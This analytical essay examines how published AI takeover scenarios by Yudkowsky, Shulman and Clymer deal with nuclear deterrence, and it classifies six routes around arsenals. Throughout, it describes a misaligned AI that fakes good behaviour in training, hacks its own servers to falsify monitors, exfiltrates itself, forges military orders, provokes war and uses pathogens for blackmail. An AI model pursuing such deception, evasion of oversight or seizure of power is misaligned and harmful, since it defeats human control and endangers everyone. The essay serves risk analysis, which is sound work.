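# Why AI takeover stories avoid nuclear arsenals instead of defeating them

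## Nuclear retaliation and the ways a takeover plan can deal with it

AI takeover stories are detailed scenarios in which an artificial intelligence with its own goals gains control of the world. Researchers and forecasters have published a number of them since 2023, some as warnings and some to work out which steps a takeover would need. In most of these stories, the AI wins by using engineered pathogens, secretly controlling computers and institutions, or waiting patiently. It seldom disarms the nuclear powers, although nine states have nuclear weapons and a government about to lose its country to an AI would have reason to consider using them.

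A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not accept. Misalignment can arise because developers train a system on examples and rewards instead of writing in its goals directly. They then look at how it behaves, but good behaviour in tests is compatible with more than one goal. A system rewarded for passing safety checks might learn to be safe, or it might learn to pass checks, and these two outcomes look different only when nobody is checking. A system whose goal calls for ever more computing power has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it does not hate them.

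An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, against human wishes, gain control that humans cannot take back. Everyone might survive a takeover. The definition excludes a dictator who rules with the help of obedient machines and a rampage that engineers end by cutting the power. Nuclear weapons matter because a takeover is unfinished as long as some government can still destroy what the AI depends on.

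### Deterrence and the second strike

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by credibly threatening nuclear retaliation. An attacker who could destroy all of a state's nuclear weapons in one blow would have little to fear, so nuclear states try to keep a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. This requires the survival of some warheads, missiles or aircraft to carry them, someone with the authority to order their use, and a line of communication from that person to the crews. A state's nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and communications it uses to order and carry out a launch.

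Weapons on land are vulnerable because an attacker can learn where they are. One missile with several independently aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Leaders who fear such a strike may feel pressure to fire first, and Russia and the United States have long cited this danger as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert. Bombers on the ground are even easier targets. Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's nuclear-capable long-range bombers in 2025, reducing the fleet from roughly 67 to about 60.

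Ballistic-missile submarines, which carry nuclear missiles, are the most survivable part of most large arsenals because they are hard to find at sea. An attacker who wants to avoid any retaliation has to find every one, since a single submarine can carry dozens of warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the one British submarine on patrol carries about 40. A US submarine has 20 missiles with an average of four or five warheads each, or 80 to 100 in all. Most warheads in the US submarine force have a yield of 90 kilotons, about six times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

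Very few people have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. In the United States, the president alone can give the order and does not need Congress's approval, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Weapons Authority and Command and Control*, an online reference page. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, a survey by the Federation of American Scientists, think three men hold the briefcases that can authorise a launch in Russia: President Putin, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. One of the other two must cosign an order from Putin. In China, the authority rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, according to *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming attack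 and choose a response, according to the same commentary. This leaves aside any arrangements for automatic launch, or for officers to fire without a leader's order.

A takeover attempt could provoke a nuclear response even if it used no nuclear weapons. In 2024, Russia's government published five conditions for using nuclear weapons, which Kristensen and colleagues reproduce. One is the use of any weapon of mass destruction against Russian territory, which would include a pathogen. Another is action against critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces, and this is broad enough to include a serious cyberattack. The United States declined in its 2022 posture review to promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

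However, these policies are written for an identifiable enemy. The Russian conditions on pathogens and infrastructure both refer to an adversary. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes the current US strategic war plan as a family of plans against Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. If an AI works in secret, a president may not know whom to retaliate against.

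### The arsenals in 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were retired and waiting to be dismantled. About 4,012 were deployed on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and 2,100 to 2,200 of those were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The table below lists six of the nine states with their missile submarines. The other three, Pakistan (170 warheads), Israel (90) and North Korea (60), hold the rest of the stockpile, and none of them is thought to have deployed warheads.

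| State | Warheads in stockpile | Deployed warheads | Missile submarines | At sea or in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 13 | about 11 in service |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 14 | usually 8 to 10 at sea |
| China | 620 | perhaps 34 | 6 | one on near-continuous patrol |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4 | 3 in service |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 4 | at least one at sea |
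| India | 190 | perhaps 12 | 3 | occasional patrols by one boat |

The US, British and Chinese figures add up to roughly ten to twelve submarines at sea on an ordinary day, not counting Russian, French or Indian boats. Not all of them are ready to fire immediately. Kristensen and colleagues think that four or five of the American boats at sea are on "hard alert" in their patrol areas, while another four or five could reach full alert within hours or days.

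All of these numbers are estimates, and they are getting less certain. New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States exchanged data on their deployed forces, expired in February 2026. Without the treaty's limits, Russia could in theory raise its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent, though its government has indicated it plans to stay within them for now.

Nuclear weapons would threaten the data centres an AI runs on, their power supply, the plants that make its chips and the factories that make everything else it needs. They would also threaten any state that sided with it. These are mostly large targets in fixed places, which nuclear weapons are well suited to destroy. Many of them are inside the nuclear states, however, so a president might have to choose between firing on his own country and not firing at all. How much the threat deters an AI depends on how much its plans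 still rely on things a warhead can destroy.

### Six ways to deal with an arsenal

A takeover plan that takes these weapons seriously has six ways of dealing with them.

The most direct way to deal with nuclear retaliation is to *disarm* the other side by destroying or disabling its weapons before anyone can use them. An AI might locate every missile submarine at sea and sink them all in the same hour that other weapons destroy the silos. Human armies have managed only small parts of this, and at some risk. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions, and both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, a column for the Arms Control Association, cites India's attack when he warns that AI-guided strikes on nuclear infrastructure could set off nuclear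 retaliation. A disarming strike that leaves some weapons working may provoke their launch.

An AI *seizes* an arsenal when it takes over the power to launch it, for example by breaking into a military network and sending missile crews an order they cannot tell from a real one. According to Kristensen and Korda, AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems, but analysts assume that it does so mainly in support work such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring. The commentary in AI Frontiers argues that no government will ever hand the launch decision to a machine, because no leader would give away the most important decision of his life. A US defence law for 2025 and an agreement of late 2024 between Presidents Biden and Xi support this view. The argument is good as a claim about what governments will grant, but it has much less force against the possibility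 that an AI steals the power to launch. Kimball sees a growing international consensus that a launch decision needs a "human in the loop", but notes that the principle still has no agreed definition.

An AI can also leave the weapons under human control and provoke nuclear states into fighting each other. During a tense week, it might release a forged video of one leader announcing war and feed false radar tracks to the other side. AI Frontiers reports that fabricated images and recordings have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Missiles that manoeuvre around sensors may also cut the time leaders have to decide to less than ten minutes. However, some of the warheads may land on data centres the AI needs, because it does not choose the targets.

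An AI *captures* an arsenal by winning the trust of the people and institutions that command it, or by replacing them. Suppose a president gets every intelligence briefing from an AI adviser and fills the senior defence posts with people it recommends. Any decision to launch or not to launch would then be genuine. Kimball thinks leaders under stress are vulnerable to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's analysis over one's own judgment. AI Frontiers cites a contrary finding that only 3 percent of Americans would trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", but this is weak evidence about a leader who has had ten years of good advice from the same system.

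The fifth way is to *absorb* retaliation by being dispersed, hidden or quick to rebuild. Copies of an AI might run on concealed computers on several continents, with robots and stored parts to restart production after a war. Factories are harder to hide than software, though, and an AI that loses its chip plants has to build new ones before its computers wear out.

Lastly, an AI can *outwait* the arsenal by giving no one a reason to launch until retaliation can no longer change the outcome. It might work helpfully for a decade, until it runs the factories, the power grid and most of the army's equipment, and only then stop taking instructions. Those ten years of work would not meet any of Russia's five published conditions for using nuclear weapons, which all describe an attack or the start of one.

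Stories in which an AI releases a pathogen also fit into the six ways, because a plague kills people but doesn't explain why nobody fired while there was still time. If nobody knew who had released it until too late, the AI outwaited the arsenals. If the AI's hidden machines survived the strikes that followed, it absorbed the retaliation. The six ways classify the takeover stories, and one story may use several. For example, an AI could capture one government, provoke a war between two others and absorb the damage.

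### Three explanations for the missing disarming strike

The authors may think that deterrence would work even against a very capable AI, because it could not be sure of destroying every weapon and so would plan around retaliation. The best evidence for this would be a plain statement by the authors, in the story or in their other writing. A plot in which the AI delays its open move because of the missiles, or gives something up to avoid a launch, would also be evidence. An author's belief that a superintelligent system could easily switch off the arsenals would be evidence against it.

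The other routes may instead be easier to write. A story can cover a secret pathogen with a laboratory and a few paragraphs, whereas a convincing disarming strike has to explain how the AI finds submarines and targets hundreds of silos, to readers patient enough to follow. The relevant evidence is the writers' own account of how they chose the plot, such as a note on discarded drafts or a remark that they picked a method because readers would believe it. An admission that a real AI would probably do something else would also count.

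The third possibility is that the author has not modelled nuclear forces at all. Silence alone is weak evidence of this, since an author who had thought hard about submarines might still leave them out of a short story. The evidence is stronger if the plot includes an event that would require a president to decide whether to launch, such as an open attack or mass deaths with a known culprit, and the story never mentions that decision. Mistakes are also evidence, such as misstating who can order a launch or treating an arsenal as a single machine that one intrusion can disable.

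Several of these explanations can be true at once, and different ones may fit different stories. An author might believe that deterrence works, so never examine the nuclear forces in detail, and also like having a simpler plot.

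## Yudkowsky and Shulman in 2023

In the first half of 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman each explained how an AI might take over the world. Yudkowsky gave one short example and said that a smarter mind might think of something better. Shulman spent about an hour on hacking, robots, threats and alliances, and he did discuss nuclear weapons, including how an AI might find the submarines that carry them.

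### The email scenario as a lower bound

Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that tries to make sure advanced AI does not kill everyone. On 29 March 2023 he published an article in TIME about an open letter that called on AI laboratories to take a six-month pause from training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He had refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. In his view, if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will most likely die.

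Yudkowsky spends one sentence of the article on how this might happen. An AI that starts with only an internet connection orders biological material by email and uses it to build artificial life or microscopic factories. He had described the same plan at more length in a 2022 post, *AGI Ruin*, where the AI also bribes or persuades a helper who doesn't know he is working for an AI. The plan ends with tiny self-copying machines that spread around the world and kill everyone within the same second. In 2025, he and Nate Soares published a far more detailed story about an AI called Sable.

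In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky calls the plan his "lower-bound model". A lower bound is a value that a quantity cannot fall below. Someone who has watched a weightlifter raise 100 kilograms knows that he can lift at least 100, and does not know how much more he could manage. Yudkowsky's argument has the same form:

1. A superintelligence, as he uses the word, beats every person and the whole of human civilisation at every mental task, so it can find any plan that he can find.
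2. He can describe one plan that would kill everyone and that physics seems to allow. He chose microscopic machinery because researchers had already analysed in detail what it could do.
3. A superintelligence could therefore kill everyone in at least this way, and it may know a better one.

Yudkowsky makes the last point plainly in Adams and Hoffman's *Full Transcript* (2023), from an interview on their podcast Bankless, where he says that this is the disaster that would happen if the AI were only as smart as he is.

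An author who wants a lower bound needs only one plan that works, so the absence of nuclear arsenals from Yudkowsky's example reveals almost nothing about what he thinks of deterrence. Even if he believed that a superintelligence could quickly locate every missile submarine, he would have no need to include that in the example. But he chose a plan that critics would find hard to dispute, which is some evidence that plans that avoid the arsenals are easier to write.

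The plan has to get past the nuclear powers, or it would not work and would not be a bound. It does this by secrecy and speed. Yudkowsky told Adams and Hoffman that a smart AI "doesn't announce itself", and in a later session with listeners, which Adams and Hoffman's *Transcript* (2023) reproduces, he added that the world need not know about the building work while it goes on. The AI waits until it is ready to strike, although the wait might last only days. No president has to decide whether to launch, because no president knows there is an enemy, and then the presidents and the missile crews die together. The timing matters because if people died over several weeks, the survivors would have time to work out who was responsible and to fire.

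### Air strikes and the risk of nuclear exchange

The TIME article presents nuclear war as a risk that governments should accept to stop AI. Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the big computer clusters, limit the computing power anyone could use for training, lower that limit over the years and track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wanted the others to be willing to destroy the cluster with an airstrike. He also wanted them to declare that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would run some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop a large training run.

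Some readers took this as a preference for nuclear war. Vice, for example, titled its article *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Yudkowsky replied on 31 March that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first and still supported the taboo against it. He meant the risk that a nuclear state might retaliate after ordinary bombs had destroyed its data centre. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, objected that he wanted governments to commit in advance to military strikes even against nuclear powers. Yudkowsky's reply confirms that he did.

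In Yudkowsky's example, Britain, the United States and China come to believe that a large Russian data centre could kill everyone, and Russia threatens to answer any attack with nuclear weapons. He argued that the three would attack even if they were certain Russia meant it, because they would expect to die otherwise. The danger is that Russia thinks they are bluffing and builds it anyway. He therefore wanted the allies to announce their intentions early and clearly, and he blamed the start of both world wars on a failure to do this. He did not expect any of it to become policy.

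Yudkowsky had clearly thought about how nuclear threats work between states. In the session with listeners, he said that nobody has started a nuclear war because nobody would profit from firing a few weapons when many more would follow, and because everyone could foresee the result. He contrasted this with AI laboratories, which in his view make money until one of their systems kills everyone.

These remarks concern governments, and the air strikes come before a superintelligence exists, while a bomb can still destroy the data centre. Yudkowsky does not say in TIME or in the *AGI Ruin* scenario whether the threat of retaliation would restrain an AI that was already running. The closest he comes is in a podcast interview, reported second-hand in Shortform's summary *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025). According to the summary, he named nuclear weapons as one way people could threaten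 an AI's goals, and so as one reason for it to get rid of people. He also said that an AI would avoid alarming people until it could survive without them. If the summary is right, he thinks the arsenals give an AI a motive to kill everyone and a reason to keep quiet beforehand, but this does not mean he thinks deterrence would work.

### Shulman's steps from hacking to physical power

Shulman had studied global catastrophic risks for years, partly with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a June 2023 podcast episode, Patel asked him how an AI with bad goals could overpower humanity. Shulman thinks that if a takeover is likely, people should be able to sketch several rough versions of one. Patel raised the common reply that people can't say how a chess program will beat them, and anyone who could would play as well as the program. Shulman answered that even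 if nobody can predict the moves, people know that strong chess players build a good position first and turn it into captures later. Similarly, nobody can name the software flaw an AI will exploit, but people know a fair amount about hacking, weapons research and power politics.

Shulman deliberately left out microscopic machinery. He told Patel in the first half of their conversation that people disagree about whether it would work, and that he could reach many of the same conclusions without it. If the doubters are right, Yudkowsky's example does not establish a lower bound, and Yudkowsky would need another plan, perhaps one slow or visible enough for the missiles to matter.

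Shulman's account starts after AI systems have taken over most AI research, which they do inside the data centres of a few large companies. They behave well during training, because training would alter any system that misbehaved, and they wait for an opportunity. Their decisive step is to hack the computers they run on. People control an AI with software, including the program that corrects it after a mistake, the tools for inspecting its inner workings and the monitors on what it does online. An AI that controls the servers can falsify the results from all of these, so people keep getting reassuring reports and keep building what the AIs need. Shulman thinks humanity could lose at this point without noticing.

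If the AIs then wait, people build the means of takeover for them. Governments that distrust each other build robot factories and automate their armies, because a country that held back would be helpless against one that did not. Eventually a government gives an order to its army, much of which might be only months old, and the army does not obey. By waiting, the AIs have avoided having to defeat the nuclear arsenals. They may also have seized some of them, depending on how far the government had automated its nuclear forces, which Shulman does not specify. If AI still did only support work in nuclear command, a government might lose control of all its robots and still have human crews in its submarines.

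Some AIs might act early because newer systems could replace them or someone could uncover the plot. Such an AI would have little equipment of its own, so it would start with work that mostly takes thought. It might steal cryptocurrency, as the North Korean government does, and hire people under false pretences. Shulman does not think this would be enough, because tens of billions of dollars would not pay for an army the size of a nation's.

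A biological weapon would give the AI much more power. Shulman says biological weapons depend less than other weapons of mass destruction on heavy equipment such as centrifuges and uranium mines. In his account, the AI uses the weapon mainly as a threat. A government that finds out what is happening may want to destroy the server farms. To deter such an attack, the AI shows that it can kill most of the people in every country. Shulman compares this to a superpower's position under mutually assured destruction, where neither side attacks because each can destroy the other.

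Patel objected that a government should prefer losing most of its population to losing everything to an AI. Shulman replied that the people deciding would not know they were going to lose everything. They would be choosing between certain death now and letting the AI go on building robots, in the hope that it would keep its promises to treat them well. He grants that the threat alone would not win the world, but thinks it would hold off many countermeasures. In this case the AI outwaits the government by blackmail. The government knows it has an enemy and has a reason to fire, but it holds back while the AI builds machines that can survive without people. Shulman adds that an AI might also release a disease and protect only those who surrender, which would lead some leaders to hand over their states. An AI that won a nuclear state this way would have captured its arsenal.

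The AI could also win governments over with offers. Countries behind in AI might trade land, labour and factories for the most advanced technology, and Shulman mentioned North Korea, China and Russia as possible partners. Patel doubted that any government would be so stupid. Shulman answered that the AI would be a better negotiator than any human, that it could threaten leaders personally, and that each government would worry about another one accepting first. He compared the AI to the Spanish conquerors of Mexico, who were few but attracted local allies that did most of the fighting against the Aztecs and later lost their own independence. All three countries have nuclear weapons, so a deal with any of them might bring an arsenal over to the AI's side, though Shulman did not make this point.

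### Submarines, seeds and deterrence

An AI needs fewer allies if it can make each of them stronger. Shulman recalls that in the initial fighting in Iraq, US forces inflicted about 100 casualties for each one they suffered, and he credits much of this to better-aimed weapons. He expects AI to similarly improve the analysis of sensor data. It "may find where all those subs are", he told Patel, so that an attacker could strike them first. It might also find the nuclear weapons that countries such as India and Pakistan move by truck. Cyberattacks could disable other forces of countries that had not joined the AI, and its allies would soon be too dangerous for anyone to attack.

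Shulman is therefore describing a disarming strike, so at least one early writer on takeover had thought of it. But he gives it only a few sentences in a three-hour recording. He does not say which sensors would find a submarine, how long the search would take, or how the allies would hit every boat before any crew fired. He also presents the strike as one of several methods that contribute together, so his account does not depend on it.

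Shulman says that "mutually assured destruction may have much less deterrent value on rogue AI". He reasons that developers constantly create and delete copies of a system during training, so the goals that training produces are unlikely to include the survival of any particular copy. An AI with such goals can succeed as long as some copies survive along with the means to rebuild. Shulman calls those means a seed, which might be a remote site with enough equipment to make tools that make more tools, until an industrial economy has grown back. An AI with several hidden seeds could start a nuclear war to destroy as much as possible outside them. Of the six ways, this is absorbing the retaliation. The AI might also seize weapons or provoke others into using theirs to start the war, but Shulman does not say whose weapons it would use or how.

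Shulman admits that a seed would be extremely demanding technologically. The supply chains for computer chips are enormous, so a seed built with today's technology would have to be very large, and a small one would need technology that the AI had yet to develop. Until then, the AI's server farms would be easy to identify and destroy, so he expects a takeover to begin in secret if it can. He also thinks deterrence could still matter between rival AIs, because if two destroyed each other, the others would benefit.

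Shulman's AI is thus vulnerable early on and much less so once it has seeds. The idea that authors avoid nuclear arsenals because they trust deterrence fits only the early period of his account, and even there he talks about people destroying servers, which ordinary bombs could do. He put the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five, partly because AIs would find it very hard to plot while people kept testing them and training away whatever they caught.

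Some of the missing detail about submarines may be deliberate. Shulman told Patel that he had long been reluctant to discuss concrete details of an AI takeover because he feared some people would see only the competition between countries and overlook the danger to all of them. By 2023 he had decided that governments and the public needed to understand the situation. That worry would still be a good reason not to dwell on how one country could destroy another's nuclear forces.

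## Clymer's 2025 story: a provoked war, then pathogens

Shulman gave submarines a few sentences, but in Joshua Clymer's February 2025 story, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, they are a reason for the AI, U3, to change its plan. U3 works out that a plague would spare submarine crews and some pilots, so it first tries to set off a nuclear war between the United States and China, but the war stays conventional. Once the plague has begun, both countries fire nuclear missiles at Russia, which has surrendered to U3, but U3 survives and wins. U3 tries two of the six ways to deal with an arsenal, first provoking a nuclear war, which fails, and then absorbing the retaliation.

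Clymer researches AI safety at Redwood Research, though he wrote the story in a personal capacity. He calls it his worst nightmare and says it is not a prediction. In an interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon* (2025), he put the chance of an AI takeover at maybe 40 percent, and the chance of AI that broadly competes with people within a year at about 30 percent. If both happened, he said, events would go roughly as in his story. He thanks Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Ryan Greenblatt for conversations that inspired the story. Kokotajlo and Larsen also co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario published two months later, so the two stories are not fully independent evidence of what researchers expect.

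### Why U3 cannot wait

U3 belongs to a fictional company, OpenEye, which trains it by rewarding success at programming and research. Its goals drift during training, and it reasons in strings of numbers that the company's researchers mostly can't read. In March 2026 it plants malicious software throughout OpenEye's data centres. From then on it decides the result of every experiment, so it can mislead researchers about which lie detectors work. This is the same decisive step as in Shulman's account. Clymer adds that discovery might not help, because cleaning the computers would take people nearly six months and OpenEye's closest American competitors are only four months behind.

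U3 then stops guarding the company's secrets and lets an informant for Israeli intelligence take a copy of the model. Within months U3 is running in Israeli, Chinese and Russian data centres, and it reaches the open internet from a carelessly built Russian server. There it earns money from remote jobs, financial trades and scams, and spends the money on hidden clusters with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips.

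Shulman's AIs could wait for governments to automate their armies, but U3 has to act while people still have all the soldiers, aircraft and satellites. Rival AIs are becoming more capable and more numerous, and one of them has already accused U3 of being misaligned. Clymer said in the interview that each passing day also makes it more likely that OpenEye will find out and replace U3.

U3 plans to bring humanity down to its own level by using a weapon to make society collapse, and then to rebuild industry faster than anyone else can. It has to make the weapon in secret, and Clymer reasons that this favours a self-replicating weapon, which a small group can produce out of sight and which will still spread across the world. U3 chooses engineered pathogens. Clymer told his interviewer that he did not know whether a superintelligence would build this kind of weapon and that it was "just an example".

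### The submarines and the forged war

At this point U3 could destroy modern society, but Clymer writes that a bioweapon "would not guarantee victory". The pathogens would not reach the crews of nuclear submarines, or fighter pilots whose commanders had rushed them into makeshift shelters. The surviving militaries could then bomb U3's new industrial bases before they grew. Clymer doesn't specify whether the submarines carry nuclear missiles or are only nuclear-powered. Those with missiles would be the greater danger to U3.

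U3 expects to win this fight anyway, but it prefers better odds and decides to let the great powers damage each other first. Clymer is therefore not assuming that deterrence works. Because of the surviving forces, U3 adds months of plotting to its plan, but it does not give up the attack. Clymer admits in the middle of the story that he struggled to invent plans for a mind far beyond his own.

The plot starts in March 2026, when U3 tricks an assistant in the Chinese leadership's compound into writing a memo about an invasion of Taiwan in three months, and has him leave it where a CIA informant will pick it up. U3 plants more false clues through hacked messaging apps and blackmailed officials until the CIA is confident that the invasion is coming. Meanwhile, U3 convinces Chinese leaders that the United States is planning to strike their AI supply chains. They find this believable because the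 United States has been sending forces to the Pacific and producing more munitions.

In July, U3 telephones a US warship near Taiwan in the voice of a military commander and orders a strike on a Chinese base. An officer checks the authentication codes, which match, and approves the strike. The strike surprises the president, but he does not want to admit a mistake to voters and thinks war was probably coming anyway. Congress authorises force. China sinks the ship and fires missiles at targets in Hawaii, Guam, Alaska and California, while American missiles hit Chinese data centres and bases. After two weeks both sides have used most of their conventional long-range missiles.

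U3 was attempting what scholars call a catalytic nuclear war, one that a third party provokes between two nuclear powers. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, revisits this Cold War idea, which many had considered unworkable, and argues that digital technology has made it more plausible. A shorter version of his argument, Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, describes a "double-sided" attack like U3's, in which the third party deceives both states and each blames the other. The same article notes that in 2016 a website made up an Israeli threat, and Pakistan's defence minister responded by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. But no catalytic nuclear war has happened, and Johnson acknowledges that leaders might expose a deception by talking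 to each other privately. In Clymer's story the president could have done this, since he knew that he had not ordered the strike.

U3 had hoped for a full nuclear exchange. It doesn't get one because national security officials are suspicious about how the war began.

It is hard to say how likely such restraint would be. *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Cancian, 2025) describes 15 runs of a game about a war over Taiwan in 2028, played by members of the US national security community. The teams playing China used nuclear weapons in seven of the 15 runs. *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, by Cancian and Heginbotham, reports that some games ended in a ceasefire without nuclear use and three ended in a nuclear holocaust. Cancian warns that these counts are not probabilities, partly because the players acted as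 military commanders, and political leaders might be more or less cautious.

In the games, the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when a Chinese invasion was failing, typically in the third to fifth week, and the players feared a defeat that could threaten Communist Party rule. In Clymer's war, China has not invaded anything and the plague arrives after two weeks, so the strongest motive in the games is missing. A report on two other Taiwan games, summarised in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report*, also found little pressure to use nuclear weapons.

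On the other hand, Clymer's two countries bomb each other's home territory. The NZ Herald describes war games run by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which both sides tried to attack only military targets and still crossed each other's red lines. In one, China struck Guam with a nuclear weapon and the United States replied with a nuclear attack on a Chinese port. Clymer's conventional war is believable, but so is the nuclear war U3 wanted, and U3 could not have counted on either.

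A nuclear exchange would also have harmed U3. Its most capable copies run in OpenEye's data centres and others run in China, so it would have lost most of its computing power. Trying to provoke a war only makes sense if U3 was already prepared for that loss.

Clymer also does not explain why U3 did not try to seize the nuclear weapons, or say whether it considered forging a nuclear order. U3 could imitate a commander and supply valid codes for a conventional strike, but a nuclear order would have to appear to come from the president, which is presumably much harder to fake.

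### Surrender and retaliation

The story's dates conflict. The war begins in July 2026, but the pathogens appear in June 2026, "only two weeks after the start of the war". June is probably a mistake for August, because U3 starts work on the weapon in March, needs about four months, and releases it four weeks after finishing. August would also fit the ending, in which survivors go over every day before September 2026 and wonder what they could have done differently.

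The United States and China make peace when people start dying in cities around the world. U3 stays hidden until a fifth of humanity is dead. Then it contacts heads of state in their underground shelters and offers vaccines and resistant crops to any country that surrenders. The United States and China ignore the offer. Russia accepts, and U3's soldiers fasten an explosive around President Putin's neck.

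U3 gives up its best protection when it reveals itself, because until then no government could be sure whom to retaliate against. American and Chinese commanders can still launch missiles, and U3 expected half of humanity to be dead within another two weeks. In exchange, it gets the surviving people and industry of the countries that accept its offer, though Clymer does not say that this is why it chose that moment.

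The two countries then fire land-based nuclear missiles at Russian cities and destroy much of their infrastructure. Analysts in improvised shelters search satellite images for U3's camps, and the militaries attack the camps with the few long-range missiles left from the war. By January 2027 only 3 percent of humanity is alive, and no country can still resist.

### What happens to the submarines

Clymer gives the submarines as one of his reasons for the war but does not mention them again. A full nuclear exchange might have solved U3's problem, because the crews would have fired many of their missiles at the other country. A conventional war would not have, because missile submarines stay hidden and take no part. When the provocation fails, the submarines are still at sea with all their missiles, and U3 releases the pathogens anyway.

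These submarines carry more than half of deployed US warheads. The US Navy deploys 220 submarine missiles at any time, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimated in 2024 that these missiles carried roughly 970 of about 1,770 deployed warheads, compared with 400 on the land-based missiles that Clymer's Americans do fire.

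The submarines might not fire because U3 has cut their communications, since a crew can't find targets on its own and needs to receive coordinates and an order. Or they might run out of food after a few months, even though they make their own air and fresh water, and have to return to a poisoned coast. Clymer uses neither explanation. His commanders can still order a launch from land, so at least part of the chain of command is working.

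The unused warheads also weaken U3's main defence, which is to build decoys. Many of its camps contain only a few soldiers and empty boxes under a canopy. If analysts had found 50 real bases and 200 decoys and couldn't tell them apart, a military with 100 conventional missiles would hit about 20 of the real ones. With 970 nuclear warheads, it could hit all 250 sites more than three times over. Decoys work in the story because the attackers have run short of conventional missiles and don't use their nuclear warheads.

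Even that shortage is only partial. *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, supports Clymer's timing. In CSIS's war games, the United States ran out of some long-range precision weapons in less than a week of fighting over Taiwan. But CSIS's *Last Rounds?* (2026) points out that US forces could carry on with cheaper, shorter-range bombs. Aircraft have to fly closer to drop these and need control of the air. Bombing would be difficult in Clymer's war, because the air bases are worn down and U3 has drones that crash into reconnaissance planes. Neither problem applies to a ballistic missile launched from a submarine.

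### Why the missiles hit cities

Russian cities are plausible targets because they do not move and American planners have prepared for war with Russia for decades, whereas each of U3's camps has to be found. Russia's factories and engineers also now work for U3, so destroying them would slow its rebuilding. But nothing in the story prevents the two countries from also firing nuclear missiles at the camps their analysts find. A 90-kiloton warhead would wreck tents and light buildings for kilometres around, so an approximate position would be enough. A president might hesitate to do this to a camp in his own country, but Clymer describes no such hesitation, and U3 has bases on every major continent.

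The more urgent target in Russia would be its nuclear forces. Russia has the world's largest stockpile, and its president now takes orders from U3, so U3 may control that arsenal if the officers who would have to cosign and carry out a launch still obey. U3 could then warn the United States and China that it would answer any attack on Russia or on its camps with nuclear weapons. Clymer never mentions the Russian arsenal. U3 doesn't threaten anyone with it, and the Americans and Chinese don't try to destroy it or seem to worry that it will be used against them.

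This suggests that Clymer modelled nuclear forces for only one step of the plot. He saw that they could survive a plague and gave U3 a plan for dealing with them. After the plan fails, he treats nuclear missiles as just another bombardment for U3 to endure. In the interview, he says that U3 would collapse society and then "outrace humans at rebuilding an industrial base", but he doesn't mention the war or the submarines. The omission is weak evidence because the conversation soon turned to biology, but it fits a story in which the nuclear step is an addition to the main plan.

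### Whether hidden bases could survive

U3's bases hold batteries, AI hardware, excavators, concrete mixers, manufacturing machines and weapons, all under large canopies that make them harder to see from space. U3 has recruited its workers from criminal groups and cults and protected them from the disease. They start by making simple things such as radios, cameras and protective suits. U3 also disables satellites with malicious software, feeds false information to spy networks and keeps its bases moving.

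Cancian's games give some support to the idea that moving targets can survive. In two of them, the US team launched large nuclear attacks on China's nuclear forces, but China still had enough mobile missiles to destroy several American cities. Cancian also thinks it would take thousands of nuclear strikes to destroy Chinese or Russian ground forces spread over their own territory. Forces packed into a small area were far more vulnerable. In one game, eight warheads neutralised the Chinese troops on Taiwan.

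A mobile missile is a finished weapon on a truck, though, and its crew only has to hide until it fires. A factory that keeps moving produces little, and the electricity, raw materials and deliveries it needs all leave traces. U3 could spread the work over many small sites, but that would put more trucks on the road between them.

Clymer's version of Shulman's seed is easier to build in one respect, because U3 has stored some hardware and does not have to make chips straight away. It only needs to produce drones and missiles faster than dying countries can repair theirs. This may be enough to win the war, but U3 would have far less computing power than it had in OpenEye's data centres, which would not run for long without a working power grid. Clymer doesn't say what happens to those data centres, or whether U3 is still as clever without them.

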